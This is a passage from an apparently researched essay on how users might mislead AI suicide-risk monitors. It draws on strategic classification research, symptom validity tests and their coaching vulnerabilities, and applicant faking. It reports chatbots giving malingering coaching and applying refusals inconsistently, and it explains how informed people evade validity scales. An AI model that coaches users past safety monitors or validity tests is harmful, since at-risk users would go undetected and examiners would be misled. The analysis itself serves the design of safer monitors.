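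The conclusion depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If the sender and the receiver want the same thing in every situation, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, both sides do as well as they would if the sender sent random messages. Crawford and Sobel found that between these extremes, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

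In a simple example of how this might apply to someone in crisis, the user's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The company wants the strength of its response to equal the risk, while the user wants a response that is weaker by 0.1. Users can then send two believable messages, "lower" for risk below 0.7 and "higher" for risk above it. The company responds to each message with the average risk of the users who send it, which is 0.35 for "lower" and 0.85 for "higher". A user at exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so everyone below the line prefers to say "lower" and everyone above it prefers to say "higher". The messages are vague, since "lower" covers both a user at 0.65 and one at no risk, but users send them honestly.

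If the user wants a response weaker by 0.25 or more, the line moves to 1 and everyone says "lower". If the gap shrinks to 0.05, three different messages become possible. So users' statements about themselves are more informative when they find the consequences tolerable. People who fear involuntary hospitalisation, as many of Blanchard and Farber's therapy clients did, have a wide gap. A company can learn more from the same words by offering a response that fewer people dread, without changing the classifier.

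People may also dislike lying, even when they can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, for instance because documents would expose them. Someone who hates lying is somewhere in the middle. Kartik's earlier paper, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003), combines cheap talk with a second kind of message in which misreporting carries a penalty. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the results come arbitrarily close to those of pure cheap talk, so a very slight reluctance to lie doesn't protect a monitor much.

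Reluctance to lie probably explains why some people who deny suicidal thoughts on a form then admit them to a counsellor who asks again. It is a better defence against false statements than against omissions, since a user who would feel bad about lying to a chatbot may have no trouble leaving something out.

### How much weight to give the statement

In the example, the clearing rule lets the statement override everything else in the conversation. A company could instead let the statement lower the score by a modest amount. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) concludes that this amount should be smaller than the data seem to justify.

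In their model, each person has a natural level, η, which is what the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability, γ, which is how strongly the person responds to incentives. The designer sees only

x = η + mβγ

where β is the weight the designer puts on x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate. For a monitor, x could be how reassuring a conversation reads, and η how reassuring it would have read if nobody had been scoring it. The more the designer relies on x, the more people inflate it.

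Inflating x does harm because people inflate it by different amounts. If everyone inflated it by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount. But a reassuring conversation may come from someone who is fine or from someone who has read about the monitor, and the designer cannot tell which.

Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m is 1, η and γ both have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. A naive designer studies people who don't know they are being scored, finds that x equals η, and gives x a weight of 1. When people respond to a weight of β, the best weight for the new data is 1 ÷ (1 + β²), which is 0.5 when β is 1. People game less at 0.5, so the next estimate rises to 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.68. That weight is the best one for the data it produces, so a designer who updates the rule on new data has no reason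 to change it.

But the best weight is lower still, at 0.59. Reducing the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens how well the designer uses the data, because error changes very little near its minimum, but even a slight reduction discourages gaming and makes the data more accurate. In this example, the mean squared error is 1.00 at the naive weight, 0.32 at 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59, with the constant in the rule adjusted to suit each weight. The naive weight does no better than ignoring x altogether, which also gives an error of 1.00.

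Most of the improvement comes from recognizing that users respond to the scoring. The last step, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59, helps less and is harder to maintain. Once the weight is 0.59, users game the monitor less, and a new analysis would give 0.74 as the best weight. A company that routinely retrains its classifier on recent conversations would therefore raise the weight again and end up back at 0.68.

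The step also depends on users responding to the company's own rule. Frankel and Kartik note that a single bank in a competitive market gains nothing by underusing credit data, since borrowers will keep polishing their records for the other banks. Chatbot users may similarly pick up a general idea of what chatbots react to, in which case one company's restraint will hardly change what they type.

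The best weight stays above zero in the model because x always contains some truth. It approaches zero as manipulation becomes easier, which agrees with Hardt and colleagues' result on features that take no effort to change. Frankel and Kartik also describe conditions that reverse their advice. A designer should put more weight on x if they want to encourage the behaviour being measured, or if they value the ability to game the measure, as a college might if skill at preparing for a test also predicts good grades. A company might want users to give explanations because they help the chatbot answer better, which would be a reason to reward explanations a little more than their accuracy as evidence deserves.

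Their mathematics applies to a sliding scale, not a yes-or-no decision, so 0.59 doesn't indicate how to set an actual monitor. The direction of the advice probably still applies. A company that estimates the value of a mitigating statement from conversations held before anyone knew the rule will trust it too much.

If the company can check what people say, it can deter false statements instead of lowering the weight. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models the cost of a false claim as the effort of making it plus the chance of detection multiplied by what the person loses if caught. In one example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misstate their assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught lying. If the lender catches 5% of false statements, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If the lender catches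 40%, lying costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The lender can then put a feature back into its scoring rule that would otherwise have been worthless.

A company could check some claims of legitimate purpose in this way, for example by asking for proof of where someone works. It cannot check whether a person intends to kill themselves, and a penalty for hiding suicidal thoughts would add to the fear that made the person hide them. Checks also produce false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti calculate that society does best with just enough checking to deter false claims, because any further checks only produce more false accusations. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while someone weighing everyone's interests would choose milder penalties and more checks. A company is in much the same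 position as that firm when a ban does little harm to the company and a great deal to the user.

### Keeping the rule secret

All of this assumes that users know the rule. Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy, the obvious defence, "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when users try to work out a hidden rule. It defines the price of opacity as the designer's error rate when users have to guess the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. If the price is positive, the designer would have done better to publish the rule.

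Their main test used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The designer used Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets the threshold on the assumption that applicants will game the rule. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from a sample of other people's applications and results, then adjusted their own application. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results.

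The errors hurt applicants as well as the lender. With small samples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have got a loan under a published rule failed to get one. The designer had set a high bar to allow for expected gaming, and these applicants didn't know where it was. Ghalme and colleagues also used the site's real social network to simulate what individual users could learn from their friends. One woman would have got a loan with her original application, but nearly everyone she could learn from had been turned down, so she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her details and was rejected. A user whom a monitor has scored wrongly could make the same mistake by adding explanations that make the conversation look worse.

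This argument for publishing a monitor's scoring is weaker than it first appears. Ghalme and colleagues compared open and secret versions of a rule built to withstand informed users. The clearing rule in the example was not built that way, and it worked well only while people at risk had not heard of it. Publishing it would cause the drop in sensitivity to 24%. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the price of opacity is negative, meaning that secrecy helps. Their result is a reason for a company not to assume that a robust rule will stay accurate if users have to guess at it, but it is not a reason to publish the weight of a statement that anyone can easily make.

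Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied designers who keep changing a hidden rule. Their users cannot see the current version and respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as college applicants look up last year's cut-off scores. Hiding the rule can then multiply the designer's mistakes, by a factor that grows with the length of users' memories and can reach ten if each older rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it. The factor also grows with the number of different kinds of people who can make themselves look the same, and a sentence that anybody can type would make that number very large. These are worst cases, and they assume that some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly even after people had responded to it, which is far from true of any suicide risk monitor.

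Users' ignorance of the scoring rule may also protect a monitor less now that they can ask a language model for advice. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admission. The simulated people did not know the scoring rule and followed advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, all older than the models people use now. On average, their scores rose about as much as the theory predicts for people who respond to the rule directly, and in some settings more. The advice spread effort more evenly across features than the theory predicts, so the theory described the group better than it described individuals.

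Some of the gains were genuine, since a person who follows advice to get more education becomes a better candidate. Most people also already have a fair idea of what the decision-maker looks for in these settings. They know less about what a suicide risk monitor looks for, and a chatbot may decline to help someone get past it. Still, the simulated users did well without a leak or a long study of other people's results.

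### People in acute distress

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) lists two assumptions behind the standard model: users know the classifier perfectly, and they can work out their best response to it. Most studies also let users respond only once. These assumptions are reasonable for a company optimising its website for a search engine, but much less so for someone who is thinking about suicide and has heard somewhere that chatbots call the police.

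That person probably has the rule wrong, and may hide more than the actual rule gives them reason to. Some people may also copy what others say has worked for them, and a few researchers have begun to include this behaviour in their models.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, consider what happens when people do not calculate as the model assumes. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. All three could matter here. Someone frightened of hospital admission may give too much weight to a small chance of it, and someone who already expects the worst may not bother to manage the impression they make.

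A designer who assumes users are rational can make two kinds of error. The first, which Lv and colleagues call under-defence, occurs when people manipulate more than the designer expected and the rule lets too many through. The second, over-defence, occurs when the designer sets a stricter rule to counter manipulation that never happens and rejects people who presented themselves honestly. A monitor that treated every reassuring statement as calculated would make the over-defence error with users who were telling the truth. Lv and colleagues deal with general biases in decisions such as loans and investments, and did not study people in crisis, whose thinking may differ in other ways.

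The model also assumes that a person knows what they are hiding and wants one particular result. But a sincere denial can stop being true later the same day, and many people both want help and fear it. Sophie Rottenberg told a chatbot what she kept from her therapist, although she could have told neither. For someone like her, a denial may end the only conversation in which she is being open. A person asking for help with a weapon gives up nothing by claiming a good purpose, so the model fits that person much better.

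## How symptom validity tests work and what coaching does to them

Psychologists who examine people for courts and insurers expect some of them to slant their answers. A claimant may win more compensation by seeming more ill, and a parent in a custody dispute may do better by seeming perfectly well. Claiming more symptoms than one has is called over-reporting, and people who hide suicidal thoughts do the opposite. Examiners check for distortion in either direction with symptom validity tests, which estimate whether a person's account of their symptoms is credible. Some of these tests are separate questionnaires, while others, called validity scales, are sets of items within a longer questionnaire.

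Much of the research concerns the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire about personality and mental health. Its second edition, the MMPI-2, has 567 true-or-false statements, and two newer versions, the MMPI-2-RF and the MMPI-3, contain revised forms of many of the same scales. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well these scales work on people who know about them. A chatbot company has no such questionnaire, but it faces much the same problem when users learn how its monitor scores them.

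### What exaggerators get wrong

People who pretend to be ill have to choose which symptoms to claim, and few of them know how common each symptom is among real patients. Most methods of detecting exaggeration take advantage of this. All the test items quoted here are invented.

"My headaches are worse in rooms with an even number of chairs" is an example of a rare symptom. Someone faking mental illness might mark it true because it sounds like a sign of illness, but hardly any genuine patient would. One such answer proves little, since people misread questions and some patients do have strange symptoms, but a dozen are harder to explain. The MMPI-2's Fp (Infrequency-Psychopathology) scale has 27 items, most of which its developers chose because psychiatric patients seldom endorse them.

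Few members of the public would mark "I often wake before dawn convinced that something terrible is my fault" as true, but many people with severe depression would, so the item is only quasi-rare. The developers of the older F (Infrequency) scale chose its 60 items by looking only at presumably healthy people. Rogers, Sewell and colleagues (2003) point out in *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* that a quarter of people in clinical samples endorse 15 or more of these items. A high F score can therefore mean exaggeration or serious illness.

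The MMPI-2's Dissimulation scale consists of items based on mistaken stereotypes, like "Since I became depressed, I have not laughed once." Depressed people do laugh, sometimes to hide how they feel, but many people imagine that they don't. People who exaggerate their symptoms and share this stereotype reveal the exaggeration by imitating it. The items date from the 1950s and cover misconceptions that professionals were found to share with everyone else.

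Examiners can also compare obvious items with subtle ones. "I feel hopeless about the future" is an obvious sign of depression. "I read the same page twice more often than I used to" is a subtle one, because many people don't realize that poor concentration is a symptom. A genuine patient may mark both, while an exaggerator tends to mark the obvious item and overlook the subtle one. However, test developers struggle to find items that look irrelevant to mental illness but are related to it, and some research suggests that the obvious items work just as well alone.

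Exaggerated memory problems need a different approach, because anyone can fail a memory test on purpose. Suppose an examiner shows someone 50 pictures, then 50 pairs that each contain one of those pictures and a new one, and asks which picture in each pair they have seen before. A person who remembered nothing would have to guess, and would get about 25 right. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is about 1 in 300. Someone who scores 15 very probably recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones.

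A score below chance is about the strongest evidence of faking that a test can provide, but most people who fake don't score that low. Examiners therefore usually set the pass mark well above chance, at a level that most people with real impairments can reach. This catches more fakers, but a failure then has more possible explanations. The method has no counterpart for suicidal thoughts, because the examiner knows which pictures the person saw but has no record of what the person has been thinking.

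### Scales for denial

People who deny their problems can answer no to every question about symptoms, as a healthy person truthfully would. A scale for denial therefore has to detect people who claim to be better than healthy people are.

In *Detecting underreport in real-world assessment contexts*, Gonzalez, Novo and Farrajota (2022) describe the three main MMPI-2 scales for detecting underreporting. L (Lie) measures the denial of common faults. An invented item is "I have never been late for anything", which is true of almost nobody. K (Correction) measures defensiveness, the tendency to minimise psychological difficulties. An invented item for this scale is "I hardly ever worry about how things will turn out". Plenty of people could say so honestly, but someone who answers every such question calmly may be hiding something. S (Superlative Self-Presentation) measures claims to unrealistically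 good qualities, such as never having met anyone difficult to get along with.

K also helps detect exaggeration, because genuine patients usually keep up some defences and people who fake illness tend to forget to. MMPI scores are standardised to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. In an early study that Rogers and colleagues cite, among students who faked illness, the men averaged about 36 on K and the women about 33. Some examiners subtract K from F, since a person who reports a great many unusual symptoms with no reserve is unlike most patients.

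A person who hides only suicidal thoughts may not score high on any of these scales. They can admit to being late, worrying and disliking a colleague, and still answer no when asked about suicidal thoughts. Many of the therapy clients and patients described earlier similarly admitted to part of their risk and hid the rest.

### Denial compared with exaggeration

Psychologists use an effect size, often written d, to express how well a scale separates two groups. It is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the examiner sets the threshold so that 10% of honest people exceed it. The scale then flags 39% of the people who are faking if d is 1, and 76% if d is 2.

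Most of the numbers come from simulation studies, in which researchers instruct volunteers to fake symptoms. The researchers know who was faking, but the volunteers have little at stake. Known-groups studies compare real examinees whom researchers have classified using independent evidence. These studies are more realistic, but their results depend on the classification being right.

Effect sizes also depend heavily on which honest respondents the feigners are compared with. Rogers and colleagues pooled more than 70 studies and found that people feigning illness differed from presumably healthy people by a d of 4.05 on the F scale, but from genuine patients by only 2.21. The lower figure is the relevant one because an examiner has to tell feigners from patients.

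For denial, Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2002 meta-analysis by Baer and Miller, which found that under-reporters differed from honest responders by an average of 1.25 standard deviations on the MMPI-2's under-reporting measures. That is clearly less than the figures for exaggeration on F and Fp. But exaggeration is not always so easy to detect. *Detection of Overreporting of Psychopathology on the Personality Assessment Inventory* (Hawes and Boccaccini, 2009) reports effect sizes between 1.13 and 1.48 for a rival questionnaire's three measures of exaggeration when the people faking had not been coached.

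| What the scale detects | Effect size (d) | Fakers flagged if 10% of honest people are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration, F scale, compared with genuine patients | 2.21 | 82% |
| Exaggeration, Fp scale, compared with genuine patients | 1.90 | 73% |
| Exaggeration, Personality Assessment Inventory | 1.13 to 1.48 | 44% to 58% |
| Denial, MMPI-2 under-reporting measures | 1.25 | 49% |

The last column is calculated from the effect sizes using the bell curves described above, which real scores don't follow exactly. It suggests that a typical under-reporting scale would miss about half of the people who deny their problems, even when no one has told them how the scale works.

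*CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting* (2025) tested whether the newest MMPI detects both exaggeration and denial. Researchers randomly assigned 484 undergraduates and adults recruited online to answer honestly, exaggerate or deny. The volunteers completed the MMPI-3 and the CAT-PD, a questionnaire about traits related to personality disorders. Both kinds of faking raised scores on the scales meant to detect them, with effect sizes from 1.04 to 4.87 across the two directions, a range too wide to show whether denial is harder to detect. The study also had no patient group, and the F scale's drop from 4.05 to 2.21 shows how much that can inflate the results for exaggeration.

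Effects look smaller among people who have a real reason to deny problems. In *Self-deception in forensic self-reports*, Arce, Fariña and colleagues (2025) compared the MMPI-2 answers of 223 Spanish parents in custody disputes with those of 100 parents from intact families. The parents in dispute scored higher on K (d = 0.46) and S (d = 0.65) and reported fewer clinical symptoms, but the two groups did not differ on a scale of positive mental health.

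Arce and colleagues explain that simulation studies tend to overestimate effects, while comparisons like theirs tend to underestimate them because only some parents in a custody dispute are pretending. They cite estimates of about a third. If that third differed from the comparison group by 1.25 standard deviations and the rest did not differ, the two groups' averages would be about 0.42 standard deviations apart, close to the result for K. The custody study is therefore consistent with the laboratory figure and may show the same effect diluted by honest parents.

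The custody study also tested whether the parents were knowingly biasing their answers. Some psychologists regard high scores on K and S as a sign of self-deception, meaning that people sincerely believe their own flattering account. Arce and colleagues reasoned that self-deceiving parents would under-report subtle symptoms as well as obvious ones, since they would not be picking out the answers that look bad. The results suggested instead that the parents consciously controlled the bias. This fits strategic self-presentation, though researchers can observe only a pattern of answers.

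Denial is probably harder to detect than exaggeration. The effect sizes alone are only moderate evidence of this, and a stronger reason to believe it is that a false denial can be identical to a true one.

### Coaching about the illness and coaching about the test

Coaching means giving test takers information before a test. Disorder-based coaching describes the condition, for example by listing the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Detection-based coaching explains how faking is detected, for example by telling test takers that the questionnaire contains validity scales and how people avoid triggering them.

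In 2021, Maria Aparcero and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of both kinds, which Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises and quotes at length. They pooled 99 studies of 19,536 people and compared the MMPI-2 validity scores of honest responders with those of people who exaggerated or invented symptoms, with and without coaching.

Disorder-based coaching made no difference to how well the scales worked, but detection-based coaching helped people escape detection. It cut the F scale's effect size by about 40%, to 1.19, and the Fp scale's by about 10%, to 1.29. The effect sizes are Hedges's g, which is nearly the same as d but corrects for small samples.

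| Scale | Effect size, no coaching | Effect size, detection-based coaching | Fakers flagged, no coaching | Fakers flagged, detection-based coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (quasi-rare symptoms) | about 1.98 | 1.19 | 76% | 46% |
| Fp (rare symptoms) | about 1.43 | 1.29 | 56% | 50% |

The percentages are again calculated by assuming that scores follow bell curves and that each scale flags 10% of honest people. They are only a rough guide, partly because the honest groups in these studies included healthy people as well as patients.

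The F scale probably lost more because advice about it is easy to follow. Its items look abnormal to almost anyone, so people who learn that claiming too many looks suspicious can claim fewer. To get past Fp, exaggerators need to know which symptoms real patients seldom have. A warning that such items exist doesn't identify them, and exaggerators still have to claim some symptoms to seem ill.

That advantage is limited because, although Fp lost less to coaching, it had started from a lower level, and the two scales ended up roughly equal. In their meta-analysis, Aparcero and colleagues considered both still effective, and with coaching the effect sizes across all the scales they studied ranged from 0.89 to 1.95. Coached exaggerators also had less extreme scores than uncoached ones. Aparcero and colleagues therefore advise examiners who suspect faking, especially after coaching of this kind,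 to weigh evidence from interviews and from other people as well as the test.

Disorder-based coaching may have failed because exaggerators already knew the main symptoms. Most people can guess that depression involves sadness and hopelessness, but they don't know how many symptoms patients usually have or how severe those symptoms are. A list of symptoms may even encourage them to claim more. Knowing how an AI risk monitor scores them would probably help users mislead it more than general knowledge about suicide or weapons would.

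All these results concern exaggeration, so they provide little evidence about how well a monitor would withstand coached denial. A rare-symptom scale works because people who exaggerate have to claim symptoms, and they may claim ones that real patients rarely report. A user who denies suicidal thoughts doesn't have to choose which symptoms to claim. The nearest equivalent for detecting denial would be a reassuring statement that people at risk make but safe people rarely do, and it is not obvious that one exists.

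### Coached denial

There is much less direct evidence on coached denial, and the findings are mixed. In *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995) offered college students incentives to under-report symptoms on the MMPI-2. One group received no information about the validity scales, one received general information and one received details. A comparison group took the test normally.

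The under-reporting scales separated the uncoached group from the students who answered normally, but were much less effective against both coached groups. General information was enough to weaken them, which suggests that a person can get past a denial scale without a leaked scoring key. The Wsd scale, which measures socially desirable answering, showed promising resistance to coaching. Berry and colleagues concluded that coaching may enable some people to under-report undetected.

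Bolinger (2009) reached a more encouraging result in a master's thesis, *Detecting Coached Underreporting on the MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF*. Undergraduates took the MMPI-2 normally, then again a week later after being coached on how to under-report. The L and K scales, along with their revised versions in the MMPI-2-RF, still distinguished the coached answers from the normal ones.

The two findings can both be true, because a scale may become much less effective and still show a difference between group averages. Bolinger also compared students with themselves, which makes small changes easier to see. An examiner usually has to decide whether a person is hiding something from only one set of answers. The 1995 result is more worrying for that purpose, because it comes from a direct comparison of coached and uncoached denial.

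Both studies also tested college students, most of whom presumably had little to hide. Someone who is suicidal and wants to go home from hospital has much more to hide and a stronger motive to hide it. That motive might make them more careful, but distress might make them less careful. Neither study can show which effect is larger, so it would be unwise to assume that L and K would protect a monitor's questions about suicide from informed users.

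### Chatbots as coaches

In the older studies a researcher did the coaching, and in real life the coach might be a lawyer or a friend who has taken the test. A chatbot can now coach people at any hour and answer their follow-up questions. Gershan, Schoenfeld and Grabb (2025), in *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering*, examined how well a chatbot would do this. In February 2024 they asked ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time, 15 questions about mental illness, malingering (faking or exaggerating illness for an outside benefit) and the insanity defence, repeating each question five times.

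Three forensic psychiatrists each rated all 75 answers. Of the 225 ratings, 80% were "accurate", 14% "partly accurate" and 6% "inaccurate". Thirteen answers got an "inaccurate" rating from one psychiatrist, and none got it from more than one. The psychiatrists had no scoring guide, so some of the apparent errors may have been rating mistakes.

They agreed most about ChatGPT's answers on typical and unusual symptoms of psychosis. This could be a problem for rare-symptom scales, which work because people can't tell which symptoms patients seldom report. Aparcero and colleagues would class a description of typical symptoms as disorder-based coaching, which made no difference. Reliable information about unusual symptoms is closer to what a person would need to know to avoid detection by Fp.

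ChatGPT 3.5 could produce individual symptoms of schizophrenia but struggled to combine them with the manner and tone of someone who had the illness. Its imaginary patient sometimes described his own confusion with an insight and whimsy that a real patient would be unlikely to have. ChatGPT also gave different answers to the same question, so a person who relied on it repeatedly might tell an inconsistent story. A forensic psychiatrist also has evidence, such as surveillance footage, that could contradict a rehearsed account.

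The chatbot refused an open request to help someone fake an illness, but Gershan and colleagues found that it applied its limits inconsistently. They also note that psychiatrists can probably write better questions than most people.

*Performance* validity tests, which include the picture test described above, face a similar threat. For *Does generative artificial intelligence pose a risk to performance validity test security?* (2024), researchers questioned ChatGPT-3 and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) in 2023 and again in 2024. Depending on the chatbot and the questions, raters judged 24–41% of the answers a moderate or high threat to test security in 2023, and 17–31% in 2024. The share of inaccurate answers fell from 35–42% to 16–28%.

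The improvement in accuracy came from ChatGPT, whose answers posed a similar level of threat in both years. Bard's answers changed little in accuracy or threat. Both chatbots objected to requests for help with faking, and more strongly in 2024. But a refusal only stops people who say they want to fake, and someone can ask what a memory test measures for innocent reasons.

These studies tested models that companies have long since replaced. Gershan and colleagues expected more capable models to do better. Current models surely know more about psychology, but they may also refuse more consistently. Neither study measured the most important result, whether people who consulted a chatbot then scored differently on a validity test. The simulated loan and job applicants described earlier raised their scores by following a chatbot's advice, which is a reason to think the coaching would work. But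 they were trying to look good under a scoring rule and had no validity scale to get past.

### Why examiners want two failures

If an examiner wrongly concludes that an honest person is faking, that person may lose their benefits, their treatment or their court case. Missing a faker also does harm, but most experts consider a false accusation worse, so they recommend thresholds that flag no more than about 10% of honest people (a specificity of at least 90%).

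That limit applies to one test, and examiners often give several. Suppose honest people take five tests, each with a false-positive rate of 10%, and the results are independent. The chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of honest people fail at least one. This 41% consists of the 33% who fail exactly one (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) and the 8% who fail two or more.

An examiner who treated any single failure as proof would therefore accuse two honest people in five. Requiring two failures brings that error rate back below 10% and can still catch most fakers. If each test catches half of them, again independently, 97% of fakers fail at least one of the five tests and 81% fail at least two. The two-failure rule would then accuse fewer honest people and catch more fakers than a single test would.

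Real tests are correlated, though. Rogers and colleagues report that F and Fp correlated at 0.75 among nearly 51,000 patients, so an honest patient who scores high on one will often score high on the other. If five tests measured exactly the same thing, an honest person who failed one would fail all five. The two-failure rule would then wrongly flag 10% of honest people and catch only half the fakers, which is no better than giving one test. The rule works best with tests that detect faking in different ways, such as a rare-symptom scale and a memory task.

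The same trade-off arises with denial. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that treating a high score on any one under-reporting scale as a sign of denial wrongly flags more honest people, while requiring high scores on several scales misses more under-reporters. In their study of 1,378 people in Portugal, requiring high scores on L, K and S together best distinguished the groups. The group that appeared to under-report the most consisted of people whom employers were assessing.

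A 10% false-positive rate is also tolerable only where faking is fairly common. Arce and colleagues cite two estimates of how often people distort their answers in forensic evaluations, mainly by exaggerating: 40% (±10 points) and 15% (±15 points). They warn that such figures rest on impressions because nobody has a complete record of who was faking. If a test caught half the fakers and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, 77% of those it flagged would be faking at a base rate of 40%, but only 47% at a base rate of 15%. Acute risk among chatbot users is far rarer than faking in these evaluations, so a risk monitor with the same error rates would be wrong about a larger share of the people it flagged.

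### Genuine patients who fail

Some honest people are much more likely than others to fail these tests, and they are often the most ill. *The Effectiveness of the MMPI-2-RF in Detecting Feigned Mental Disorders* (Sharf, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 30 studies. Genuine patients with major depression, or with disorders involving distressing physical symptoms, averaged above 80 on several of the scales for exaggeration, including the revised F scale. That is more than three standard deviations above the general population's average. Aparcero and colleagues found that people faking scored around 100 on most of the older MMPI-2 scales. Detection-based coaching lowered their scores, bringing them closer to those of genuine patients.

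The revised Fp scale did better, with effect sizes above 0.90 for telling feigned from genuine mental illness. This is the main argument for rare-symptom items, and it concerns fairness more than coaching. Because patients seldom endorse these items, the scale is less likely to misclassify a very depressed person as feigning.

A patient's diagnosis can affect scores on these scales more than whether the patient has something to gain. Rogers and colleagues found that differences between diagnoses had an average effect size of 1.31, compared with 0.43 for involvement in litigation. A monitor that treated extreme or unusual statements as signs of insincerity could easily misclassify the users who most needed help.

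The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), a separate questionnaire of 75 true-or-false items, has a particularly high failure rate. Originally, a person's account was classed as not credible if they endorsed more than 14 items. Many translated versions raised this to more than 16 because so many people failed. *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 samples totaling 8,844 patients. All had a clinical diagnosis, and none had come for a legal evaluation. An estimated 36% failed even with the higher threshold.

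Failure rates varied so widely that a new study could expect anything from 9% to 76%.

| Patients | Failure rate on the SIMS |
|---|---|
| All | 36% |
| Samples that excluded people with a possible outside incentive | 21% |
| Psychological conditions such as depression | 42% |
| Neuropsychological conditions such as dementia | 16% |
| European samples | 28% |
| US samples | 54% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 50% |
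| US Veterans Administration settings | 54% |

Puente-López and colleagues caution that these failures are not necessarily false positives. Patients may have reasons to exaggerate even in ordinary care. Treatment at the US Veterans Administration can affect decisions about benefits, and there is a similar arrangement at the German rehabilitation clinics that supplied several of the samples. Other patients may answer carelessly or misunderstand the questions. In one sample of people with intellectual disabilities, 77% failed, probably because some items resemble an intelligence test and others contain double negatives. Those patients weren't faking, but their answers may still have been unreliable as a guide to their symptoms.

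Puente-López and colleagues believe that some of the patients exaggerated, but that more than 10% of the high scores probably came from credible accounts. They therefore reject both counting every failure as faking and counting every failure as an error, as researchers often do. The strongest example is a group of 89 Italian patients in treatment for psychosis who had no known incentive to fake, 66% of whom failed the SIMS. Only 18% of the same patients failed another test, the Inventory of Problems–29, at its standard threshold, and 7% failed at the threshold meant for clinical settings.

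The gap suggests that much of the problem comes from the design of the SIMS. Four of its five parts cover bizarre or uncommon symptoms, but the part on mood counts ordinary complaints of depression, and all five are added into the total score. A severely depressed person can therefore score closer to the threshold by describing their illness accurately.

Other researchers have proposed raising the threshold to more than 19 or more than 23 for patients at high risk of a false positive. This would clear some honest patients but also some people who are faking, and there is very little evidence that it would lower the failure rate among patients to 10%. Puente-López and colleagues suggest that a revised version of the test might be better.

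## Faking on personality inventories and attempts to prevent it

Job applicants, like users who hide suicidal thoughts, gain by seeming better than they are. Many employers give applicants a personality inventory, a questionnaire on which people rate how well statements such as "I finish what I start" describe them. Most inventories cover the Big Five traits: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience. Applicants for an accounting job can tell without coaching that agreeing with "I often lose documents" would hurt their chances.

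Clinical validity scales are meant to detect people who distort their answers. Psychologists who work on hiring have also tried to detect them, and have tried to design questionnaires on which faking gives no advantage.

### How far scores move

In 1999 the psychologists Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones pooled experiments in which researchers told volunteers to fake. The volunteers raised their scores by half to nearly one standard deviation, depending on the trait and the design of the experiment.

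Real applicants inflate their scores less. In *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006) pooled 33 studies comparing job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = 0.45) and emotional stability (d = 0.44), but only slightly higher on openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11). The pattern differed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants mainly inflate the traits the job seems to need. For university admissions, ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives effects of about 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion.

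The experiments measure how much people can fake, while the applicant studies measure how much they do. Volunteers in an experiment all get the same instruction and have nothing to fear. Some real applicants answer honestly because they are afraid of being caught, dislike lying or already have the trait the employer wants. They lower the average rise in scores, as honest parents probably did in the custody study. A rise of 0.9 standard deviations in half of all applicants would produce the average of 0.45 that Birkeland and colleagues found for conscientiousness. The true share of fakers is unknown. Röhner's *New insights and approaches for dealing with response biases in psychological assessment* cites estimates from 10% to 62%.

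Applicants and non-applicants are also different people, so part of the gap between their scores may reflect real differences in personality. Huber and Kuncel (2021) complain in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* that few studies combine realistic conditions with experimental control, which makes the effect of applicant faking hard to determine.

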